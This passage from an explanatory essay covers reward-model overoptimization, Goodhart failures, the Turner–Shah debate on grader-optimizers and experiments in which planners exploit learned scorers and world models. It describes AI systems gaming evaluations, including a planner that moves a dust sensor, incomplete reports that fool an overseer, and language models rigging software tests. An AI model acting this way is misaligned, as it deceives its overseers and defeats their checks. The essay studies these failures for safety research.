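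The outcome can be bad even without heavy tails. In the example, the exploits' ratings are never off by more than 16 points, which is a light tail, yet the winner is still far worse than a random plan. The example breaks the other assumption, independence, because the largest errors fall on the worst plans. Gui and colleagues show that even bell-curve errors can make the winner worse than a random plan if the errors vary most for low-value plans.

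Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for a simple case of this. Right and wrong answers both get bell-curve scores. Right answers score higher on average (μ), but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out (σ). The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

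If the averages are one point apart, this is about 268,000 answers when the spreads differ by 0.2, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and only 7 when they differ by 0.5. A small mistake in measuring the spreads can therefore change the apparent safe length of a search a thousandfold.

The evidence from real approval models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also ran an automated search for text that one of the models overrated. A chatbot that used the best result 1% of the time would have gained 0.03 points at a divergence of 13 units. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, so they don't think the penalty alone explains why RLHF has worked. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of a learned reward model and a task, with up to 32 answers per question. In six of them,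 all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. A simple measure of overall ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the tail at predicting where limiting the search would help. In these data, the models with bad tails were usually poor rankers in general, although average accuracy can in principle miss a rare exploit.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

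Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Each corresponds to one or more of the three gaps between predicted approval and true value: the approval model mispredicts the overseer, the plan influences the overseer or the evidence, or the overseer is mistaken.

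*Regressional* failure is the optimizer's curse. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. The noise can come from the approval model's predictions or from the overseer's own judgement, so it can contribute to the first gap or the third.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches cases where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Plan B is a failure of this kind, and it falls in the first gap. A person can also judge ordinary clean-ups well and unusual ones badly, which would put the failure in the third gap. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional failure as the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it, and extremal failure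 as harder to anticipate, because it involves a sharp change.

In *causal* failure, an action breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. One version is metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Plan D manipulates the dust sensor in this way, which accounts for the second gap.

*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals, which can use any of the other three mechanisms. Whether plan D counts as adversarial depends on how one regards the planner. If the planner is the overseer's tool, moving the sensor is metric manipulation. If it is a separate agent responding to an incentive, moving the sensor is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Plan C is similarly ambiguous. The overseer trusts reports because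 complete reports are trustworthy. The failure is extremal if a search finds an incomplete report by chance, and adversarial if an agent omits readings because it predicts nobody will notice. In both cases, the error is in the third gap.

### How much a search can lose

Calculations like the one with exploits require knowing what the errors look like. Bakshi and Bose worked out what a planner can guarantee given only how widely the errors vary among the plans it considers.

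Take N proposed plans. Plan i has true value v(i), predicted approval r(i) and error e(i) = r(i) − v(i). Before any selection, the plans share the weight equally. The search then multiplies the weight of plan i by a factor w(i), and these factors average 1. With no search every factor is 1, and if the planner simply takes the top plan, that plan's factor is N and all the others are 0. The distance moved is

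s = √(average of (w(i) − 1)²)

which is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the new weights and the old. For the best of 256 plans, w − 1 is 255 for the winner and −1 for each of the other 255, so the average square is (255² + 255)/256 = 255 and the distance is about 16.

The gain from searching is the new weighted average minus the old plain average, which equals the average of (w(i) − 1) × r(i) for predicted approval and the average of (w(i) − 1) × v(i) for true value. Subtracting one from the other gives

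predicted gain − true gain = average of (w(i) − 1) × (e(i) − average error)

Taking away the average error changes nothing, because the terms w(i) − 1 average zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

predicted gain − true gain ≤ σ_e × s

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the error across the proposals.

The two sides of the bound are equal when the approval model overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the search gives it. A single exploit can cause this. Suppose the approval model rates 999 plans perfectly and overrates one more, which the search picks, by 16 points. The errors have a standard deviation of only about 0.5, but the distance moved is √999, or 31.6, and the product is the full 16 points. With ordinary errors, the bound is very pessimistic. In the bell-curve example without exploits,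 the best of 256 plans has a predicted gain of about 4 and a true gain of about 2, but the planner can guarantee a gain of only 4 − 16 = −12.

The same inequality shows when no gain is guaranteed. If σ_r is the standard deviation of the scores, the predicted gain is at most σ_r × s, so the guaranteed gain is at most (σ_r − σ_e) × s. When the errors may vary as much as the scores do, they could account for every difference between the scores, and the safest choice is not to search. When they vary less, a gentle enough search guarantees some gain, but a hard search needs much more accurate scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 plans scores about 2.8 σ_r above the average, so the errors must vary less than about 18% as much as the scores to guarantee a gain. This requirement gets stricter as the number of plans N grows, because the distance s grows roughly as √N and the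 top score only as √(log N). Picking at random from the top tenth of the plans, as a quantilizer might, moves a distance of only 3.

Bakshi and Bose also show at what point a search starts to do harm. Let the planner weight each plan in proportion to exp(η × r), where a larger η means a harder search. Differentiating the weighted average gives

rate at which average true value changes with η = covariance of v and r under the current weights

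True value therefore rises only while predicted and true value are positively correlated among the plans the search favours. The correlation across all plans can be high even when the correlation among the favoured plans is no longer positive. In the exploit example, the correlation across all plans is 0.63, compared with 0.71 without exploits. As η rises, the search puts more weight on the exploits, and once they hold about 2% of the weight, the correlation among the favoured plans has fallen to zero. Developers therefore need to test an approval model on the plans the search prefers. In Bakshi and Bose's robot tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76% while the scorers' accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed between 75% and 97%.

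### The curves for language models

The best-known measurements are older. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more ratings than people could affordably supply, so they let a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human overseer. They trained smaller approval models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then optimised a language model's answers against these. The stand-in's rating of the answers rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain:

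best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The best-of-n gain peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this gain from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger approval models had a smaller β, so their gains declined more gently. Approval models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Penalizing distance had much the same effect as stopping the training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

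If bell-curve noise were the only problem, the true rating would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline, and most of β, to extremal failure, and the shortfall in α to regressional failure. Bakshi and Bose's analysis helps to explain the start of the curve. For a gentle search, the gain is about √2 × ρ × σ_v × d, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true value across the proposals and σ_v is the standard deviation of true value. The curve therefore starts as a straight line in d, with a slope that depends on how well the approval model ranks those particular plans.

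Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

They derived this from a model in which the planner uses noisy comparisons to choose among values drawn from a bell curve. When they tested it with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and up to 300,000 comparisons, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting more data is an inefficient way to allow a longer search, since doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

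Both experiments treat the stand-in's rating as the truth, so they measure only how badly the approval model mispredicts the overseer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and that the models in their study weren't capable enough to manipulate the ratings. Plan C would have counted as a success in either experiment, because both would have taken the overseer's 8 as its true value.

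## Whether an agent should aim at evaluations at all

Larger approval models, more comparisons and gentler searches can make a high score more trustworthy, but the agent still aims at the score. In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that this aim is itself the mistake. They call any procedure that evaluates plans, such as an approval model, a *grader*. A *grader-optimizer* is an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from a grader. Turner counts approval-directed agents as grader-optimizers. He expects exploited errors in the grader to cause little trouble if such an agent can only choose among a few simple actions, but serious trouble if an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English.

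### The argument

1. The agent's main aim is a high evaluation.
2. Any grader that people can build has inputs that fool it, and it rates some of these above every good plan.
3. A capable enough search finds such inputs.
4. The agent therefore prefers them to the good plans.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and the argument depends mostly on the claim that every grader can be fooled into rating some bad plan above the best good one. A grader can overrate thousands of bad plans harmlessly if the best good plan still scores higher. One could also cap the ratings at 1, so that nothing can outscore a good plan that reaches the cap. Turner replies that many bad plans would probably reach the cap too.

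Turner's main reason for pessimism is that the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. Suppose the grader is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Turner expects that, among so many plans, some long sequence of actions would impair their minds as they studied it and make them write down a huge number. Wei Dai replied that, as the grader, he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers, and would return an error if he still couldn't judge the plan safely. Turner thought this would also fail unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust.

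Turner thinks a superintelligent agent would exploit a grader even for a simple goal, such as planting flowers or petting dogs, just as it would exploit a grader for human values. He gave about a 95% chance that people would fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. The one exception he accepts is a grader that gives 1 to a single plan written out in advance and 0 to everything else. That grader can't be fooled, but the agent then can't come up with anything its designers hadn't thought of.

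### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Baker explain the alternative with a story about a boy who has been misbehaving at school and whose mother can choose what he will care about. In one version, *value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well. In the other, *evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, and he predicts her ratings with a mental model of her.

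The two boys behave alike at first. But the mother is attracted to the gym teacher, and evaluation-child's model of her gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher, so he does a little less schoolwork and spends more time by the gym. Once he is clever enough to work out how the model produces its ratings, he finds that writing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at a certain angle gets a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to do this, because it involves no hard work.

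Value-child still plans ahead. In a longer version of the story, he meets friends who are talking about a video game, predicts that he will daydream about it in maths class, and finds an excuse to walk away. He chooses by predicting how hard he will work, and a good rating for the plan is only a by-product.

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's view in the online discussion, says the difference is in what an agent's choices depend on. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun may learn to go to the coin or to go to the right-hand corner, and the two behaviors look the same until someone moves the coin. Similarly, a grader-optimizer's choices depend on the grade it predicts, while value-child's depend on the work he predicts.

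The criticism concerns how the trained agent chooses, so developers can still use a grader in training. Foster's example is the simulated robot that learned backflips from human comparisons. The trained policy can do a backflip without having to predict a rating. Turner doesn't object to comparing options either. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

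The workshop planner is a grader-optimizer because it maximises only predicted approval. An agent that cared about dust would reject plan D, since moving the sensor removes no dust, and would gain nothing from plan C, which leaves readings out of a report. It would choose plan B only if it mispredicted how much dust the fan and door movements would clear.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the argument important but didn't accept that people should therefore avoid grader-optimizers. He argued that in nearly every promising proposal, people supply information about what is good, and this information influences which plans the AI selects. If something goes slightly wrong in that process, a capable AI selects strongly for something slightly different from what people intended. An AI that optimizes for a grader's evaluations would then choose a plan that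 fools the grader, while an AI with its own values would pursue the wrong ones.

Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. In his other examples, an AI is supposed to make diamonds. During training, it might put a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and an overseer who mistook the picture for real diamonds would reward the AI for making pictures. Or it might make real diamonds while thinking of them as pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. In the workshop, an overseer who rewarded the clean readings from a moved sensor could train an agent that values clean readings.

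Shah also said that a grader only has to be robust enough that the agent it faces can't exploit its errors, not robust to every possible plan. The earlier example with one exploit in 1,000 plans partly supports him, since a search over 25 plans did well with a grader that ruined a search over 1,000.

Turner said that he usually considers three plans at most. Shah replied that a short list isn't safe in itself, because something had to generate the plans on it. If they resemble plans that people have tried before, experience is a reason to trust them, but eventually people will want an AI to do something new. If they come from a safe subset of plans, someone has to say what the subset is and why the agent stays within it. If nothing selected them strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

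Turner also complained that a grader-optimizer works against itself, because one part tries to fool the grader while the grader is meant to resist being fooled. Shah answered that this conflict exists only if the agent has a second standard by which the grader could seem mistaken. AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises its future reward, has no such standard, and it wouldn't do better by its own measure if it stopped maximising reward. Foster conceded that he had overstated this point.

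That leaves a conflict between the agent and the people who built it. Shah thinks the same conflict arises when people give an agent slightly wrong values, and Steven Byrnes agrees. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, and the agent finds a clever way to make what it counts as diamonds, the programmer sees it as exploiting edge cases. Byrnes says the value-child picture leaves out this conflict only because it doesn't include the programmer.

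### How pure a diamond has to be

In one of Shah's examples, an AI that already values diamonds runs a fleet of diamond factories. It thinks of a process that would save energy but leave some impurities in the stones. At this scale, even a 0.001% improvement is worth a great deal. The AI isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so it spends time examining its concept of a diamond. Shah suggested that in planning how to save energy, the AI is implicitly searching for errors in that concept, and that it has to harden the concept against them. He asked how this differs from hardening a grader.

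Foster replied that the wish to make diamonds governs the whole process, including the AI's thoughts about its own thinking. If its concept of a diamond drifted, it would make fewer of what it now counts as diamonds. It therefore has a reason to look for savings that don't raise the question of what counts as a diamond, or to find a way to commit itself to 99.9% purity before relaxing its standard that far. It can still make mistakes, but no part of it is looking for them. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would accept roughly the level of impurity it had originally learned to associate with diamonds. A grader-optimizer would exploit the ambiguity if doing so raised the grade.

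Foster's reply explains why the AI wouldn't deceive itself, but the AI would take the same care to protect whatever concept training had given it, even one that included quartz.

### What aiming at evaluations adds

Turner calls an agent like value-child a *values-executor*. To build one that makes diamonds, Foster argued, developers have to make its choices depend on diamonds. To build a grader-optimizer that makes diamonds, they have to make its choices depend on the grade, and also make the grade track diamonds for every plan the agent can think of. Even if they succeed completely in giving it the intended aim, they get an agent that gains from fooling the grader. Another commenter wrote this as a sum:

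difficulty with values = difficulty of instilling the aim

difficulty with a grader = difficulty of instilling the aim + difficulty of making the grader robust

Shah agreed that there are two problems but thought they had the same root. Developers instil values by evaluating what the agent does in training. If they can't evaluate its plans accurately, they will reinforce the wrong values. If they can, they already have a robust grader, so needing one adds almost no difficulty. He admitted that this argument was loose, since an 80% solution might be enough to instil values, while a grader-optimizer needs better than 99%.

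A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an evaluator badly overrates one plan in a million, at random. An agent that tries 10,000 plans in training has a 1% chance of getting even one mistaken reward, which may have little effect on its values. A grader-optimizer that later searches ten million plans will find about ten overrated ones and needs only one. The first agent's advantage mostly disappears if the errors are systematic. An overseer who always overrates incomplete reports, as in plan C, could reward them thousands of times during training, and the agent may come to value writing them.

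Turner also argues that small flaws in values do less harm than small flaws in a grader. He thinks of values as many separate influences on decisions, called *shards*, each active in certain situations. A person who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would still like candy. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well. But if a grader overrates one plan by enough, a strong search will find it. Shah replied that he was worried about a value that points at pictures of diamonds from the start, rather than at diamonds, and not about a missing piece. An agent with that value would optimise for pictures as hard as it could.

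Turner summarised the disagreement as he understood it:

| Task | Turner's view | Shah's view, according to Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent aim at evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Give an agent the intended values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from the agent that aims at evaluations | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Get good results from the agent with the intended values | Hard | Hard |

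Foster and Shah came close to agreement. Foster still found values-executors more promising but accepted that this wasn't obvious. Shah said that, if forced to choose, he would prefer a grader-optimizer for tasks where people don't yet know what they want. A grader can give high scores to plans that help people decide between diamonds and sapphires, whereas developers who instil a value have to choose between them during training.

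### Do values hold up under pressure?

Turner claims that values steer an agent's search but aren't its target. A reflective agent can predict that searching for its highest-rated plan would turn up plans it has rated too highly by mistake, so it avoids that search. Vivek Hebbar, who discussed the idea with Turner, illustrates this with the agent's evaluator rating the plan "search widely and take whatever you rate highest". If the evaluator takes its own mistakes into account, it will give this plan a low rating.

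Humans, the main example of agents with values, aren't wholly reassuring. Wei Dai pointed out that people invent and join cults even though they consider few plans, and Turner raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. Turner also thinks one value can lead a person to misjudge a plan by another. A taste for luxury might lead someone to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase helps the economy, so that their altruism doesn't stop them.

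Another critic thinks capable agents turn their values into explicit goals. Suppose value-child moves to an island, where he studies alone and his grandmother never disciplines him. His old habits no longer fit, so to keep working he has to adopt "work hard" as a conscious goal and plan for it. A very capable agent might do this with all its values, and could get the explicit version of a value wrong and then optimise for it.

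Grader-optimizers are also hard to define. Turner sketched a program for a values-executor that starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five changes at a time, and accepts a change if its diamond shard rates the predicted result more highly. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary planner with a grader. Turner answered that a values-executor and a grader-optimizer would also think of different plans. If training had reinforced making diamonds, the program would suggest better ways to make them, but if it had reinforced high grades, the program might suggest studying the grader's code. He admitted that he had no satisfactory definition. Shah replied that the argument then depends on the agent's training history, which Turner had left out. This seems right, because the program's structure alone doesn't show which kind of agent it is.

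Turner has since reported slight evidence against the shard theory behind his account. He tried to raise a language model's benchmark scores by adjusting its internal activity, but the method failed.

### Can a grader keep pace?

Shah's good grader would have access to the reasoning behind a plan and perhaps the agent's whole training history. It would judge all plans, including plans to change its standards, by its present standards. It would reject any plan that made the agent much more powerful without also improving the grader. The agent would mostly consider plans like those the grader had experience with. Shah thinks a values-executor would need similar safeguards.

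Turner doesn't think improving the grader and the agent together solves the problem. Grading a plan may usually be easier than making one, but he thinks this stops being true when the agent knows how the grader works and is trying to exploit it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that robust grading is also unnecessary, because it is easy to describe plausible ways to train an agent without it.

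A mathematical result gives each side some support. Fluri et al. (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that an agent optimising a learned reward model is guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible if the model's average error is low enough. But for any fixed average error, some realistic sets of training data still allow the agent to do badly. Similar problems remain when developers penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy.

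According to Patel, Christiano hopes that once better graders are no longer enough, AIs will themselves work out how to align a superintelligence. People would then have to judge the AIs' solution, so this plan also depends on evaluation keeping pace with the AIs.

### Does training produce agents that aim at evaluations?

Developers who build a planner to maximise predicted approval are building a grader-optimizer on purpose. It is less clear whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces grader-optimizers by accident. Turner doubts that it does, because he thinks reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained agent need not aim at reward. Shah doesn't propose building grader-optimizers on purpose. He would use a robust grader in training, and thinks it would be acceptable if the agent turned out to aim at the grader's evaluations.

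Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that, for example, reliably chooses getting reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, which are model-free. The essay therefore gives little reassurance about agents that learn to plan with a world model.

By 2025, language models often gamed their task specifications, which people called reward hacking. Turner drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had been wrong, then decided that his essay hadn't been about this behaviour. A model might rig a software test because training reinforced similar tricks, rather than to get reward. The distinction is reasonable, but examples of cheating alone then can't show whether a model aims at reward. A better test would give the model a choice between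 a reward and the behaviour that used to earn it.

Christiano's remarks in 2026 suggest that training does produce agents that aim at reward. One of them, reported by Gibbs, is about systems adjusting to what they believe an evaluator wants. This behavior is more relevant than ordinary cheating because it depends on a prediction about the evaluator. But a model with some other aim might do the same thing to pass a test.

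## Experiments with planners that search against learned models

A planner's developers write its aim into the code, so experimenters don't have to guess what it is. Experimenters can vary how hard the planner searches and compare the score it predicts with what then happens. The prediction depends on two learned models, the world model and the approval model, and either can be wrong. Researchers first studied how planners exploit errors in world models.

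### Cheating inside a learned world

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a video game without letting it practise in the game. Monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the agent scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. A neural network learned to imitate the game from 10,000 rounds of random play, and a small controller then learned to survive inside the imitation. In early experiments, the controller found ways to exploit the imitation that don't work in the real game. It moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rounds, and when a fireball did start to form, it could make the fireball vanish by moving.

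Making the imitation's predictions more random reduced the problem. Ha and Schmidhuber controlled the randomness with a setting called temperature:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the imitation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the top row, where the temperature is 0.10. At that temperature the imitation monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so the controller didn't have to find a flaw.

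The three gaps between predicted approval and true value do not include this kind of error, because the workshop example assumed a perfect world model. Here the predicted result is wrong. The score was survival time, so no overseer took part.

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues explained in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) that testing a world model on held-out data doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the model's errors. Held-out data come from the same situations as the training data, but optimisation steers the agent towards situations where data are scarce and the model is wrong. They therefore used an *ensemble*, several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. They chose a network at random to predict each imagined step, so the agent couldn't rely on one network's mistake. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) reported that combining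 an ensemble with short imagined sequences was enough to prevent exploitation.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from the reward instead:

penalised reward = reward − λ × estimated error of the world model

If the estimate is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalised total reward the agent expects is a lower bound on what it will receive. In practice the estimate came from the model's predicted variance, which is not guaranteed to be as large as the true error.

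A recent theoretical result suggests that remedies like these will always be partial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. This definition is weak, because both policies may be so poor that no search would pick either. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur, which fits the earlier success with short imagined sequences.

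### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) looked for errors in the approval model. Its method, ReQueST, uses a world model to generate hypothetical behaviour, asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a reward model on the labels. ReQueST searches for behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which is what a planner would choose, so the user sees it before any agent acts on it. It also asks about behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled.

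One of the tests was a navigation task with a goal and a trap. The first demonstrations showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that positions past the goal in the same direction were even better. The first reward-maximising questions were therefore about positions in the upper right corner, and the user's labels corrected the mistake. The finished reward model detected every unsafe state, and the planner that used it never entered the trap. Reward models trained only on behaviour from the training environment detected no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

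Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour invented behaviour, since an agent in the training environment started far from the trap and rarely encountered it. In tests without that change of starting point, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. Leaving out the reward-maximising questions didn't hurt performance in the navigation task, so the other questions were apparently enough to find the same errors. The "users" were programs that gave labels from the true reward, so the experiments test only whether the approval model mispredicts the overseer, not whether the overseer is mistaken or open to influence.

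### A robot planner with a learned scorer

Bakshi and Bose, whose bound on how much a search can lose appeared earlier, also measured the losses. In their main experiments, the planner predicted results with the simulator itself, so its world model was perfect. They used simulations of two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and of a robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window.

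At every control step, the planner goes through the same procedure:

1. A *cloned policy*, which imitates recorded behaviour, supplies a plan for the next 20 actions. It serves as the reference policy.
2. The planner makes 256 copies of this plan and adds random noise to each.
3. The simulator predicts what each copy would do, and the scorer (the approval model) rates the result.
4. The planner takes a weighted average of the copies, with weights proportional to exp(score/λ), executes its first action and starts again.

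A large λ gives all the copies similar weight, and a very small λ puts nearly all the weight on the top-scored copy. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 "gentle search" and λ = 0.01 "hard search".

The scorers are small networks trained on pairs of clips with the Bradley–Terry formula. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs for each walking robot, and their choices matched the true ranking on 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs. For the arm, most labels came from a program designed to make some mistakes, which was right 86–88% of the time. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs without knowing which clip was better. They chose "can't tell" for 13–18% of the pairs, and about 97% of their other answers were right.

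As a control, the same planner searched with the true reward in place of the scorer. If searching harder improves results with the true reward but worsens them with the scorer, the scorer's errors are the likely cause.

### What harder search did

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Scorer, gentle search | Scorer, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
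| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The numbers are true returns, averaged over 10 to 20 runs. On HalfCheetah, harder search cut the return from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer, but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward. The worst result came from the scorer trained on 300 human labels. Hard search with that scorer opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10 without planning.

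In recordings of the drawer task with synthetic labels, the planner moved the arm into a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered, and kept it there. With human labels, it made the arm pull about 10 centimetres short of the handle. A person watching would presumably notice that the drawer was still shut, so the approval model seems to have mispredicted the overseer in both cases, much as with plan B in the workshop.

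Bakshi and Bose got even worse results with a planner that searches more effectively and rates uncertain plans optimistically. It was the best of their planners when it used the true reward, but with the learned scorer its return on the plate task was 68 and it failed in all 10 runs.

Opening the window is one of two tasks that don't fit the pattern. Its score was higher with search at every number of labels, rising from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search. Adding noise to a plan usually makes it worse, so search helps only if it more than makes up for that loss. On the window task, the noise did little damage and the scorer more than made up for it.

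Hopper is the other exception, because even the true-reward planner got worse under harder search, dropping from 575 to 396. The robot usually fell over before the end of the episode, and a planner that looks only 20 steps ahead can't predict these falls. At hard search, the planner using the learned scorer was 40 points behind the one using the true reward, which is within the margin of error. Hopper therefore gives little evidence that harder search made the scorer's mistakes more harmful.

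More labels helped on one arm task but not on another. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but still lowered it on the plate task from 977 to 319.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Developers normally test an approval model on comparisons held out from its training. The scorer trained on 300 human drawer labels got 97% of its held-out comparisons right, the best result in the study, but was the worst scorer to plan with. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels got 88% right, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true value across the planner's proposals. The Hopper scorer's correlation was only 0.08 for individual steps in the labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

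The planner's comparisons differ from those in the test because all 256 of its proposals are variations on one plan, and many are hard to tell apart. Bakshi and Bose later compared 100 pairs of such proposals by eye and called about 70 of the pairs ties. The 97% accuracy figure covers only pairs where the labeller had a preference.

Bakshi and Bose tested this explanation on the same 300 pairs, 55 of which the labeller had been unable to tell apart:

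- With all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.
- With 55 random pairs removed, it also opened the drawer in 6 of 10.
- With the 55 "can't tell" pairs removed and the rest in their true order, it never opened the drawer.

The scorer therefore needed comparisons of close pairs in particular, which a human labeller can't supply. Even with every pair ordered correctly, the planner performed much worse than the cloned policy, so 300 comparisons were probably too few.

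In most of the settings, hard search gained more per decision on average than the most cautious rule the researchers could justify, but its worst decisions were very bad. An episode on the arm has 150 steps, which gives the planner many chances to make a very bad decision.

Bakshi and Bose think the scorers failed in two different ways, though they don't claim to have proven this. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's estimate of the episode rose as the true return fell, which suggests that the planner had reached states the scorer overrates. On the plate task and with human labels, the estimate fell along with the true return. In those cases, the planner seems to have kept switching plans, dropping each one at the next step for another that looked better.

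### The same failure with other components

A perfect simulator and a scorer that reads the exact state are both unrealistic, so Bakshi and Bose replaced each in turn. With a world model learned from recorded data, the planner using the true reward still beat the cloned policy on HalfCheetah and the drawer task. Harder search against the learned scorer still lowered return, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task. A scorer that worked from camera images was about as accurate on held-out pairs as the original (87% versus 88%), but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

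They also tested best-of-n selection, in which the robot makes several noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action and executes the one that scores highest. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 copies gave a return of 530 on the drawer, compared with 755 for a single noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, best-of-n selection beat the single noisy action at every number of copies tested.

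### Comparing the fixes

The table shows the true return with several fixes. The first two methods use hard search, and the next two adjust the search strength.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
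| Calibration on 100 proposal pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

The cautious ensemble rates each plan by the average score from five trained scorers minus one standard deviation, so plans they disagree about rate lower. This worked well on the drawer with synthetic labels, where the arm strayed into unfamiliar states and the scorers disagreed, but it did little elsewhere. Scorers trained on the same labels share many mistakes, and their disagreement understated the real spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

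Gentler search was more reliable. Search with an automatic temperature, which adjusts the strength of the search at each step, outperformed the cloned policy on both walking robots. It still did poorly with the scorer trained on human labels.

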